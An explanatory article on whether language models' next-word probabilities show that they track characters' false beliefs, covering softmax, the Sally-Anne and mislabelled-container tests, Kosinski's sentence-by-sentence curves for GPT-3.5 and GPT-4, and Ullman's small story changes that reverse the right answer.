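# Reading a language model's next-word probabilities as evidence that it tracks beliefs in a story

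## Next-word probabilities, story facts and characters' beliefs

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. It generates text by picking one of those words, adding it to the end and predicting again. To test whether a model tracks beliefs, researchers write a short story in which one character misses an event, then add an unfinished sentence, called the query sentence, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the". They compare the probabilities of the candidate words, in this case "box" and "basket". If the probabilities shift when the character's knowledge changes, that is some evidence that the model tracks what the character believes. The design comes from a test that psychologists devised for young children in the early 1980s. Much of the disagreement over the results arises because a language model predicts text instead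 of answering a question as a child does.

### From scores to probabilities

Strictly speaking, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a German example in which 12 words become 27 tokens. When a candidate word spans several tokens, experimenters have to combine the tokens' probabilities. For example, if a model splits "toolbox" into "tool" and "box", the probability of the whole word is the probability of "tool" after the query sentence times the probability of "box" after "tool", for instance 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

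For each token in its vocabulary, the model's neural network computes a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, so that every result is positive, and then divides each result by the total, so that they add up to one:

P(word i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

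Here sᵢ is the score of word i, and n is the size of the vocabulary. With an imaginary vocabulary of three words, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | 2 | 7.39 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| basket | 1 | 2.72 | 0.26 | 1.95 |
| drawer | −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 4.83 |

(The rounded probabilities add up to slightly more than one.) A word's probability depends on its competitors' scores as well as its own. If the score of "drawer" rises from −1 to 2, the probability of "box" falls from 0.71 to 0.42, even though the score of "box" hasn't changed. The ratio of the probability of "box" to that of "basket" stays at 2.72, so many experimenters look at the ratio of two candidates' probabilities, or at its logarithm, the log-odds.

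Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log-probability of "toolbox" is the log-probability of "tool" plus that of "box" after "tool". Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) scored longer location names by this sum in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, an early study of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-3. Surprisal is the log-probability with its sign reversed. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 adds as much surprisal as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, so the log-probability can change a lot even for a word that the model would hardly ever produce.

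### Base and post-trained models

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has learned to continue text, not to follow a user's requests. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and continued with "The small dog crossed the road."

Further training changes this. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on many examples of instructions with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they train it to favour responses that people or other models ranked higher. In a last stage, they reward correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics, and teach the model to write out its reasoning before answering. A post-trained model has gone through some or all of these stages.

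For a base model, the probability of "box" after a query sentence can be read fairly simply as an estimate of how often text like this would continue with "box". After post-training, the same number also reflects what raters and automatic checkers rewarded. Trott and colleagues wanted to know how much a system could learn about beliefs from the statistics of language, so they left out models trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback. The GPT-3 version they used had still received some training in following instructions, so this did not fully exclude the effects of post-training. Models trained to reason raise another difficulty, because they normally write intermediate steps before answering, and a probability taken directly after the query sentence comes before any of those steps.

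### The false-belief test in children

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to understand people in terms of what they want, believe and intend. A true belief is a poor test of this ability. If a child predicts that someone will look for chocolate in the drawer, and the chocolate is there, the child may simply be reporting where it is. If the person has a false belief about where the chocolate is, the correct prediction is different from the chocolate's actual location.

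Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test on this idea in 1983 and gave it to children aged three to nine, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. In the best-known version of their story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story for a study of autism, using two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. In that study, 23 of the 27 typically developing children correctly pointed to the basket, compared with 4 of the 20 autistic children.

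The second form of the test uses a mislabelled container instead of a moved object. A child sees a crayon box, says there are crayons inside, and opens it to find candies. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. Experimenters can also ask what the child thought was in the box before opening it, in which case the false belief is the child's own earlier one.

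Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of both forms. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and each further year multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.94, which puts children of 56 months at about 75%. The youngest children scored far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers because they kept naming the place where the object really was. Similarly, if a language model scores well under 50% on false-belief stories, that suggests its probabilities follow the facts of the story.

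The two forms were equally hard for children. It also made no significant difference whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look or what he would think, say or know. This is a useful benchmark for language models, for which a change of verb can matter a good deal.

Researchers still debate what the test measures in children. Some psychologists hold that three-year-olds understand false beliefs but fail because the task places too many demands on memory, attention and language. Most studies therefore include control questions, such as where Maxi put the chocolate and where it is now. In the conditions Wellman and colleagues used for their main analysis, children answered these correctly 98% of the time on average, so forgetting the story cannot explain much of the failure there. The meta-analysis supports a real change in understanding during the preschool years, but it does not show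 that the test measures only belief reasoning.

### Why each form needs a true-belief control

Control questions about the facts are not enough for a language model. In one story by Trott and colleagues, Sean puts a book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket. Anna comes in, and Sean leaves for the kitchen. With Sean out of the room, she takes the book out of the box and puts it in the basket. He then returns, wanting to continue reading.

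The right completion of "Sean thinks the book is in the" is "box". But a model could favour "box" without tracking what Sean knows, because he put the book there, because the box came first in the story, or because "book" and "box" tend to occur together. The true-belief control rules out these explanations by changing only when Sean goes to the kitchen. He now watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so the right completion is "basket". He still leaves and returns, and the book still ends up in the basket. A model that always prefers "box" therefore gets every false-belief story right and every control wrong.

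A model can also answer the mislabelled-container question correctly without tracking Mary's belief, because a crayon box makes the word "crayons" likely whether or not she has looked inside. A suitable control keeps the label the same but has Mary look inside first, or fill the box with candies herself, so that the right answer becomes "candies".

True-belief stories are not enough evidence on their own either. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, point out that the character in such a story knows everything the reader knows, so a model can complete the sentence correctly just by reporting the facts. The evidence comes from comparing the model's next-word probabilities in the true-belief and false-belief versions of the story.

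### Facts, beliefs and what an author would write

Sean's story contains one set of facts and two characters' beliefs about them, and different query sentences ask about different parts of this.

| Query sentence | Sean is away during the move | Sean watches the move |
|---|---|---|
| The book is in the | basket | basket |
| Anna thinks the book is in the | basket | basket |
| Sean thinks the book is in the | box | basket |

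The first row covers the story facts (also called the world state in papers), meaning what is true in the story at that point, regardless of who knows it. Only the last row should change between the two versions.

A next-word probability estimates what a writer will write next. It does not directly measure the facts of a story or its characters' beliefs, and writers do not always write down what a character believes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of writers who had begun "Sean goes to get the book from the" would follow Sean's mistaken belief and write "box". Another 25% would write "basket", because they had lost track of who saw what or wanted to hurry Sean to the book, and the other 15% would write something else, such as "shelf". A model that predicted these writers perfectly would give "basket" a probability of 0.25, but this would not mean there was a 25% chance that Sean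 believes the book is in the basket.

Next-word probabilities also depend on what is usual in the world. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might correctly predict that Anne will look for it in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens.

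The author's wording matters too, because readers assume that authors mention things for a reason. Hu and colleagues discuss a test item about a hard drive that holds audio files but is labelled "video files". The story introduces the label with "Yet, confusingly". An engineer's boss then tells her that the drive contains audio and that she should ignore the label, so she ought to believe the boss. But the word "confusingly" suggests that someone in the story will be confused. A model may therefore assign a high probability to a continuation in which the engineer is wrong. The test will count this as a failure to track her belief, even though it was a reasonable prediction of what the author would write.

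The same habit of reading can also produce correct answers. An author who mentions that Anna moved the book while Sean was out is probably setting up a scene in which Sean looks in the wrong place. A model could have learned this pattern from the many stories that use it. Whether that counts as tracking Sean's belief depends on how broadly the ability applies, so it helps to separate three claims.

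### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that **the probabilities change with what a character knows**. This is called sensitivity, and a model can show it without giving the right word the highest probability. Suppose a model gives "box" 0.10 and "basket" 0.80 when Sean watches the move, and 0.30 and 0.60 when he is away. "Basket" is more likely both times, so the model gets the false-belief story wrong, but the probability of "box" triples when Sean is away, as it should rise. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, therefore tested 41 models for sensitivity and reported their accuracy separately. Showing sensitivity requires many matched pairs of stories, because the stories in any single pair may differ in some accidental way. Even then, the result can be interpreted in more than one way. The GPT-3 study acknowledged that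 success could mean that the model implicitly represents beliefs, or that the false-belief test does not measure belief reasoning.

A stronger claim is that **the changes are consistent across wordings and questions**. If a model tracks Sean's belief, its probabilities should favour the same place after "Sean thinks the book is in the" as after "Sean goes to get the book from the". Its answers to questions that don't depend on Sean's belief should stay the same. For example, Rivière and colleagues ask about the character who moved the object, the equivalent of Anna, who always knows where it is. Whether Sean was in the room should not affect that answer. Such consistency makes it much less plausible that the model is relying on a single cue that happens to favour the right answer. Inconsistency is harder to interpret, because a reworded story may also be more difficult. Hu and colleagues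 note that a model can fail a story about a transparent bag because it lacks knowledge about transparency.

The strongest claim is that **an internal representation of the belief produces the probabilities**. As the network processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, from which it calculates the final scores. An internal representation of Sean's belief would be a pattern in those activations that carries the information "Sean: box" and that the network uses to score the next word. Output probabilities alone cannot establish this, because different internal processes can produce the same outputs. Researchers also need probes that try to read the belief from the activations, and interventions that alter the activations to see whether the output changes accordingly.

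This last claim is weaker than it may sound. Hu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model. The first matches people's answers, and the second uses the same computations as people. In the third, those computations also amount to a theory of how minds drive behaviour, which the model uses to infer mental states from actions. A model could represent Sean's belief, and use that representation, without being either of the last two kinds.

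## Probabilities plotted after each sentence of a story

A next-word probability taken at the end of a story doesn't show which sentence produced it. To find out, a researcher can stop the story after each sentence, add the same query sentence each time, and plot how the probabilities of the candidate words change. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University has done this twice, first for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in a 2023 preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. After criticism of the preprint, Kosinski reworked the stories, plotted new curves for GPT-4, and retitled the study *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (PNAS, 2024). The newer curves look cleaner, but one is weaker evidence than the curve it replaced.

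### How the curves are made

Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 20 stories about mislabelled containers and 20 about moved objects. The curves cover one story of each form, so they illustrate a method and do not measure how often it gives the same result. Each story has a fact query, which asks about the story facts, and at least one belief query, which asks what a character believes. For each query, the procedure runs as follows:

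1. Give the model the story up to some point, starting with none of it.
2. Add the query sentence.
3. Record the probabilities of the two candidate words.
4. Reset the model, then start again with one more sentence of the story.

The reset is an advantage over testing children. Asking a child halfway through the story what Sam believes may change how the child hears the rest. Because of the reset, earlier queries don't affect the model's later probabilities.

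It also means that a point halfway along the curve is the result for a much shorter story, which stops there and goes straight to the query sentence, rather than a reading taken partway through the full story. The query sentence also adds information of its own. In the 2024 version of the cat story, a sentence about John coming home and wanting to play with the cat comes before every belief query, because it makes little sense to ask where John will look while he is at school. So even when the story stops after John puts the cat in a basket, the model's input still indicates that he has been out.

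Kosinski also measured the probabilities differently in the two studies. For GPT-3.5, he reported the probabilities that the model assigned to the words. For GPT-4, he generated 1,000 completions of each query and counted how often each candidate came up. The popcorn story has seven sentences, so its curves have eight points, including one before the story starts. With two queries at each point, the curves took 16,000 completions.

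Counting completions introduces a margin of error, which is largest when the true probability is 50%:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The changes that matter in these curves are many times larger. The method is less informative about rare words, because a reported 0% means only that the word did not appear in the sampled completions. A word with a true probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 completions.

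Kosinski gives no reason for the switch, but limited access to token probabilities probably played a part. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Is `logprobs` being deprecated*, a user complained that the only interface for GPT-4 did not return them. OpenAI's guide to getting them from that interface, *Using logprobs*, is dated 20 December 2023, after Kosinski had run the last analyses in November.

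### The popcorn bag labelled "chocolate"

In this story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. For the fact query, Sam opens the bag and looks, and the text continues "She can clearly see that it is full of".

For the fact query, the probability GPT-3.5 gave to "popcorn" started at 0% with no story, jumped to about 70% after the first sentence and then climbed towards 100%. The probability of "chocolate" stayed close to 0% throughout, even after the sentence about the label.

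Kosinski tried two queries for Sam's belief. With the direct query, "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% at the end of the story. But merely mentioning a belief may hint that it is wrong, so Kosinski plotted the curve with an indirect query, "She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating". In the 2024 study, Sam instead phones a friend to say that "she has just found a bag full of".

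| Story so far | GPT-3.5, "She loves eating" (2023) | GPT-4, phone call (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | neither word likely | money 79.5%, gold 12.9% |
| The bag is full of popcorn | popcorn ahead | popcorn 98.8%, chocolate 0% |
| The label says "chocolate"; Sam finds the bag, which is new to her | the two words converge near 50% | chocolate gains on popcorn |
| Sam cannot see inside (2023) or does not look (2024) | chocolate about 80%, popcorn about 15% | chocolate close to 100% |
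| Sam reads the label | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% | chocolate 100%, popcorn 0% |
| Sam opens the bag and sees popcorn | popcorn about 100%, chocolate about 0% | not part of the curve |

On the fact query, GPT-4 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100% after every sentence, counting answers such as "fresh, fluffy popcorn". When Kosinski swapped the two foods, so that a bag of chocolate had a "popcorn" label, the curves swapped too.

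The phone call is a better query because Sam reports directly what she thinks the bag contains. In the other query, she may love eating popcorn whatever she thinks is in this bag, and only the word "delighted" connects her tastes to its contents. The two curves are hard to compare, however, because the model, the query, the wording of the story and the method of measurement all changed. The rise in the final probability of "chocolate" from 82% to 100% therefore can't be attributed to GPT-4 alone.

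### Which sentences are diagnostic

A sentence is diagnostic if competing explanations of the model's behaviour predict different words after it. Most sentences in the popcorn story are not diagnostic.

After the opening sentence, popcorn is the only food in the text. A model will predict "popcorn" whether it copies the food mentioned, reports what is in the bag, or tracks what Sam believes, since nothing yet suggests that she is mistaken. GPT-4 gives the right answer, "popcorn", a probability of 98.8% at this point, but this is not evidence for any of the three.

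The sentence about the label is the first that could give Sam a false belief. It also puts the word "chocolate" next to the word "label", so a rise in the probability of "chocolate" might come from the wording alone. The sentence doesn't settle what Sam believes either, because she could still look inside.

The sentence in which Sam cannot see inside is much more useful. It doesn't name either food or change what is in the bag, so neither copying nor reporting the facts would explain a change in the probabilities. Yet GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" rose from about 50% to about 80%. The rise must have come from what the sentence adds about Sam, or from something that usually accompanies such sentences. For instance, a model might have learned that characters who can't see into a mislabelled container usually end up fooled. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter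 to PNAS about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have yet to rule out learned associations of this kind.

Sam's reading of the label made almost no difference to the probabilities, although the label is her reason to think the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" was about 80% before she read the label and 82% afterwards, while GPT-4's had already reached its ceiling. Perhaps both models, like many human readers, treated Sam as having seen the label once she found the bag. They may also have been predicting the mix-up that the author had plainly set up. A story in which Sam can't read the label would help to decide between these explanations, and Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the popcorn story for this purpose.

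The last step of the 2023 curve, where Sam opens the bag, again doesn't show whether the model tracks beliefs. The text Kosinski added there ends with the word "popcorn", so the model would predict "popcorn" whether it was copying, reporting the facts or tracking Sam's belief.

### The cat moved from the basket to the box

In the 2023 story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work, and then John comes back. At the end of the story, GPT-3.5 gave "box" a probability of 100% after "The cat jumps out of the", the query that tests where the cat actually is. It gave "basket" 98% both after "John thinks that the cat is in the" and after a sentence about where John will look when he gets home.

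The 2023 story ended by stating that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which nearly gives the model the answer. The curve helps here because it shows that "basket" was already well ahead when Mark moved the cat, before the model had read that statement. In the revised story, Kosinski replaced the statement with John wanting to play with the cat.

For the 2023 curve, Kosinski also added two moves that John sees. Together with the original two, they separate belief tracking from two simpler rules:

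| Event | Where John believes the cat is | Where John last put it | Where the cat is | GPT-3.5's probability for "basket" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John puts the cat in the basket | basket | basket | basket | about 80% |
| Mark moves it to the box while John watches | box | basket | box | about 10% |
| John moves it back | basket | basket | basket | rises again |
| Mark moves it to the box while John is away | basket | basket | box | stays high |

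GPT-3.5's probabilities followed John's belief on both the second and fourth rows, with either belief query. A model that always named the place where John had last put the cat would be wrong on the second row, and one that always named the cat's actual location would be wrong on the fourth.

Another simple rule, which follows the cat until John leaves and then stops updating, does fit all four rows. In this story that rule comes close to belief tracking, but it would fail if Mark phoned John to tell him about the move. The 2024 study includes such a story among its true-belief controls, and GPT-4 had John look in the box 100% of the time in that story.

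The story behind the 2024 curve includes no move that John witnesses. Before the story gives the cat's location, GPT-4 has John looking in the box in 61% of completions and in the basket in 31%. Once John puts the cat in the basket, "basket" rises to about 100% and stays there, ending at 99.4%. This is correct, but a model that always named the place where John put the cat would produce the same flat line. When GPT-4 is asked where the cat actually is, "basket" falls from 100% to 0% after Mark moves the cat, so GPT-4 was not just repeating one word. A separate control story, in which John watches the only move, rules out the simpler rule, because GPT-4 then gave "box" 100%.

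GPT-4 continued past the diagnostic word, completing the fact query with the cat jumping out of the box and "surprising John", who had expected to find it in the basket. The query sentence doesn't refer to what John thinks, so this suggests that both locations influenced what the model wrote, although stories like this usually end with John being surprised.

### What a value of 50% could mean

Where "popcorn" and "chocolate" meet near 50% on the popcorn curve, the probability is split between two completions, each describing a Sam who has made up her mind. The split does not mean that Sam is half convinced. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) formally sets out the explicit extra step needed to get from probabilities of token sequences to probabilities for states of the world.

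At least three different situations could produce the same 50%.

- The story may be unresolved. When Sam has found the bag but the text has not yet settled whether she can see into it, some writers would have her look inside and others would have her trust the label. If they were evenly split, a perfect predictor would give each word 50%.
- The model may have failed to work out something that the text does settle. A better reader would then give a more decisive answer.
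- Cues unrelated to Sam may be pulling in opposite directions. The bag contains popcorn, its label says "chocolate", and by that point the text has used each word twice.

The difference between the first two resembles a standard distinction in statistics. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes uncertainty inherent in a situation from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. No further information would help a model predict the toss of a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy, but more data or better examples can reduce the second kind of uncertainty. The analogy is imperfect because the author of a story can settle an open question in the next sentence.

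The response to that next sentence helps to tell the three situations apart. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, explain why with a coin of unknown bias. An observer who starts with no preference among the possible biases, and has seen k heads in n tosses, should predict heads on the next toss with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses gives the next toss a 2/4 chance of heads, and one who has seen twenty heads in forty gives it 21/42, so both predict 50%. If each then sees one more head, the first observer's prediction rises to 3/5, or 60%, but the second's rises only to 22/43, or about 51%, because it was based on more tosses.

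Language models can differ in the same way even when the evidence is identical. Li and colleagues gave models either a list of coin tosses or a summary of the totals, matched the two cases on the models' estimates at that point, then added sixteen new tosses. In five of the six models that they ran on their own machines, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far in one case as in the other. Their experiments did not involve characters or false beliefs, but in stories, too, a probability is more informative together with its response to new evidence.

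A sentence-by-sentence curve shows how the probabilities respond to each new sentence. In the popcorn story, one short sentence about what Sam can see moved the two words from 50% each to about 80% and 15%. We would expect this shift if the even split reflected an unresolved story, but not if the model had lost track of who could see what. Competing cues could also explain the shift, if phrases about not seeing inside strengthen the cue from the label.

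Checking the two candidates' combined probability also helps. In the popcorn story, they had nearly all the probability between them when they were equally likely, so the model's prediction was split between those two words. If each had a probability of 0.01%, their log-odds would also be zero, but nearly all the probability would be on other words. In GPT-4's cat story, the opening values of 61% and 31% leave 8% for other places.

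Probabilities near 100% also need careful interpretation. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to flip a coin and reply only with the result. Both answered "heads" every time, with a probability of about 100%. When the prompt specified a fair coin, the probability fell only to 99.9% for GPT-4.1 and 99.8% for DeepSeek's model. The models had settled on one acceptable answer, and their probabilities did not match the coin's 50% chance of landing heads. GPT-4's near-certain "chocolate" could partly reflect the same tendency to settle on one answer.

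The probabilities may also fail to match when a story spells out the chances. Toney-Wails and Wails describe earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who gave models short texts in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles. The probability of "red" should be 17/116, or about 15%, but the models' probabilities did not reliably follow the numbers in such texts. The direction and timing of a curve's changes are therefore better evidence than its exact height.

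### What 10,000 scrambled stories rule out

The candidates' probabilities might depend only on which words a story contains and how often. To test this, Kosinski randomly shuffled the words of each of the two stories 10,000 times and gave GPT-3.5 the scrambled versions, followed by the intact fact query and both belief queries. GPT-3.5 had to get all three queries right for each scrambled story. Choosing between the two candidates at random would get all three right 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

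| Answers to the fact query and the two belief queries | Share of scrambled stories |
|---|---|
| **Popcorn story** | |
| popcorn, popcorn, popcorn | 48% |
| popcorn, chocolate, chocolate (correct) | 5% |
| chocolate, popcorn, popcorn (correct if the foods are swapped) | 1% |
| other | 46% |
| **Cat story** | |
| basket, basket, basket | 67% |
| box, basket, basket (correct) | 11% |
| other | 22% |

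Scrambling removes the difference between the original popcorn story and the version with the foods swapped, because both contain the same words. Kosinski therefore averaged the two correct patterns, which gives 3%. Both scores are below chance, so the words in the stories are not enough on their own to produce the full set of right answers.

For the cat story, however, the result is weaker than the 11% suggests. GPT-3.5 answered "basket" to both belief queries in at least 78% of the scrambled versions (the sum of the first two rows). Those are the correct answers about John's belief, but the model gave them even when the text no longer described any events. It failed mostly on the fact query, where it also tended to say "basket". For this story, a high probability for "basket" after "John thinks that the cat is in the" is therefore poor evidence by itself. The informative results are the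 contrast with the fact query and the fall to 10% after the move that John watches.

Word counts are a likely explanation. The popcorn story uses each food word twice, by design, but the cat story has "basket" three times and "box" twice. Trott and colleagues avoid this problem by mentioning each location twice and varying which one comes first and which comes last. Equal counts don't make two words equally likely, though, since the model still gave "popcorn" for every answer in 48% of the scrambled popcorn stories.

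Scrambling also destroys the grammar, the order of events and phrases such as "while John is away", leaving only the vocabulary. A model that relied on one of those phrases, without tracking anyone's belief, would fail the scrambled stories too.

In the 2024 study, Kosinski checked for effects of word order and frequency by reversing each story, so that the cat starts in the box and ends up in the basket. GPT-4 reversed its answers correctly. But this also reverses the word counts. The revised original has "basket" four times and "box" three times, and the reversed version has the opposite, so a model that always named the more frequent container would get John's belief right in both. In the control where John watches the move, the more frequent word no longer matches his belief. "Basket" is still more frequent, but John knows the cat is in the box, and GPT-4 answered "box".

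## Small changes that reverse the right answer

Kosinski posted the preprint in February 2023, and Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, replied that month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman changed a few details in the popcorn and cat stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. GPT-3.5 still mostly predicted the false belief.

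### Eight changes to two stories

In the original popcorn story, Sam forms a false belief because she can't see into the bag, can read its label and has no other information about it. Each of Ullman's changes removes one of these conditions. The table shows the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to "popcorn" and "chocolate" at the end of the story.

| Change to the popcorn story | "She believes that the bag is full of" | "She loves eating" |
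|---|---|---|
| None | popcorn 0%, chocolate 99% | popcorn 14%, chocolate 82% |
| The bag is transparent | popcorn 0%, chocolate 95% | popcorn 58%, chocolate 36% |
| Sam cannot read | popcorn 0%, chocolate 98% | popcorn 15%, chocolate 78% |
| A friend she believes tells her it is popcorn | popcorn 2%, chocolate 97% | popcorn 13%, chocolate 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn 10%, chocolate 87% | popcorn 35%, chocolate 63% |

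A model that tracked Sam's belief would have changed its answer, because Ullman altered what Sam knows. The bag still holds popcorn and the label still reads "chocolate", but if Sam can see the popcorn through the plastic, or put it there herself, she knows what is in the bag. If she can't read, she has no reason to think the bag holds either one. The probability of "chocolate" should then fall, even if that of "popcorn" doesn't rise, but in GPT-3.5 it fell by only one percentage point.

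In the cat story, GPT-3.5 originally gave "basket" a probability of 98% for both belief queries. The right answer to all four of Ullman's versions is "box".

| Change to the cat story | "thinks that the cat is in the" | "will look for the cat in the" |
|---|---|---|
| A glass chest replaces the basket, and the box is transparent | chest 94%, box 0% | chest 90%, box 2% |
| The cat sits on the basket, then on the box | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 74%, box 25% |
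| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 94%, box 3% |
| The query is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket 99%, box 1% | basket 54%, box 43% |

Ullman found that the error with transparent containers persisted when John looked carefully around the room. The same error occurred with an ordinary box that had the cat's tail sticking out.

Some of these stories are weaker tests than the transparent bag, because Ullman kept the last sentence of the 2023 cat story, which states that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. That fits badly with the version in which Mark phones John to tell him about the move. In the version about Mark, the sentence states that neither man knows what happened, although Mark moved the cat himself. A reader could reasonably wonder whether something else had happened in the room.

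The results also give some evidence that the model is sensitive to changes in the story. With the transparent bag, the ratio of "popcorn" to "chocolate" after "She loves eating" rose about ninefold, making "popcorn" more likely than "chocolate". "Box" reached 43% when the query was about where Mark would look. But Sam's inability to read made almost no difference with either query.

Even an extra space can change these probabilities. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 failed the transparent-bag story on both queries, then traced one of the failures to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag". Removing the extra space lowered the probability of "chocolate" from 53%, where it was the leading answer, to 36%. A shift of that size in a single story is therefore weak evidence about belief tracking. Spacing is much less likely to explain the 95% that GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" on the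 direct query.

### Kosinski's controls

In the 2024 study, Kosinski also made the test stricter by giving each of the 40 tasks eight stories: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four, with the foods or locations swapped. In the popcorn controls, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. In the cat controls, John watches the move, Mark tells him about it, or Mark takes the cat out and puts it back in the basket.

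A model solves a task only if it correctly answers both the fact query and the belief query for all eight stories, which makes 16 answers. Random guessing between two candidates would succeed about once in 65,000 tries.

| Version of the test | text-davinci-003 (the GPT-3.5 model in the preprint) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 90% | 95% |
| Revised stories, without true-belief controls | 60% | not given here |
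| Revised stories, with true-belief controls | 20% | 75% |

The older model's score fell by 40 percentage points when the controls were added, so many of its earlier successes probably didn't depend on working out what the character knew. A model that always assumed the character was wrong would solve none of the tasks. But the older model did better on individual questions than its 20% score suggests. If a model got each answer right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the tasks.

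GPT-4 solved 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the moved-object tasks. Kosinski compares its overall score to that of six-year-olds, but the children in those studies didn't have to get 16 linked answers right to pass.

The controls cover only some of Ullman's changes. They include a character who learns the truth from someone else, but not transparent containers, a cat on top of a box or a character who can't read. GPT-4's 75% score therefore doesn't show that it would have passed the versions the controls leave out.

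GPT-4 also gives the wrong answer some of the time on one task it is scored as passing. Sam opens the bag, looks inside and then reads the label. In 88.5% of completions, GPT-4 has her tell a friend that she has found a bag of popcorn, and in the other 11.5%, a bag of chocolate. Kosinski's scoring counts this as correct because it uses a setting at which the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. But Sam has just seen the popcorn, so chocolate is wrong, and 11.5% is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error with 1,000 completions is only about two percentage points.

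"Chocolate" never appeared when the cousin told Sam to ignore the label, or when the label was correct. So the misleading label probably still had some influence after Sam looked inside. The timing may matter, because Sam reads the label at the end of the story, and Ullman found that a label read last had a strong effect on GPT-3.5.

### How much a few failures prove

Kosinski also argues that Ullman's examples prove less than they seem to. Ullman picked two of the 40 tasks and wrote eight stories that the model failed. Kosinski compares tasks a model can't solve to white swans and tasks it can solve to black ones. Finding a few white swans doesn't show that there are no black ones, or what share of swans are white. In his view, even a large study in which a model failed many tasks could not prove that it lacks theory of mind.

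Ullman had already argued against averaging successes and failures. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 easy multiplications, such as 5 × 5, but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its score is above 99%, but the failure suggests it has memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

Eight hand-picked failures don't show how often GPT-3.5 gets beliefs right in ordinary stories, but they are good evidence against a general ability to work out what characters believe, because a model with that ability should still answer correctly when the bag is transparent.

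Kosinski also argues that a failure may have nothing to do with beliefs. Underprivileged children failed an intelligence-test item because they didn't know what a regatta was. Similarly, GPT-3.5 might have failed the transparent-container stories because it didn't understand transparency.

### Testing the transparency explanation

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this explanation by spelling out one step of the reasoning at a time in the story, which should help if the model fails because it misses that step. They started from transparent-container stories that Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind*, had modelled on Ullman's.

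In one of the 14 scenarios, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose what she loves eating. The researchers swapped contents and labels to balance out any preference for one food, and sampled 20 answers per item.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
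| It is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent and "anyone can see inside" | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

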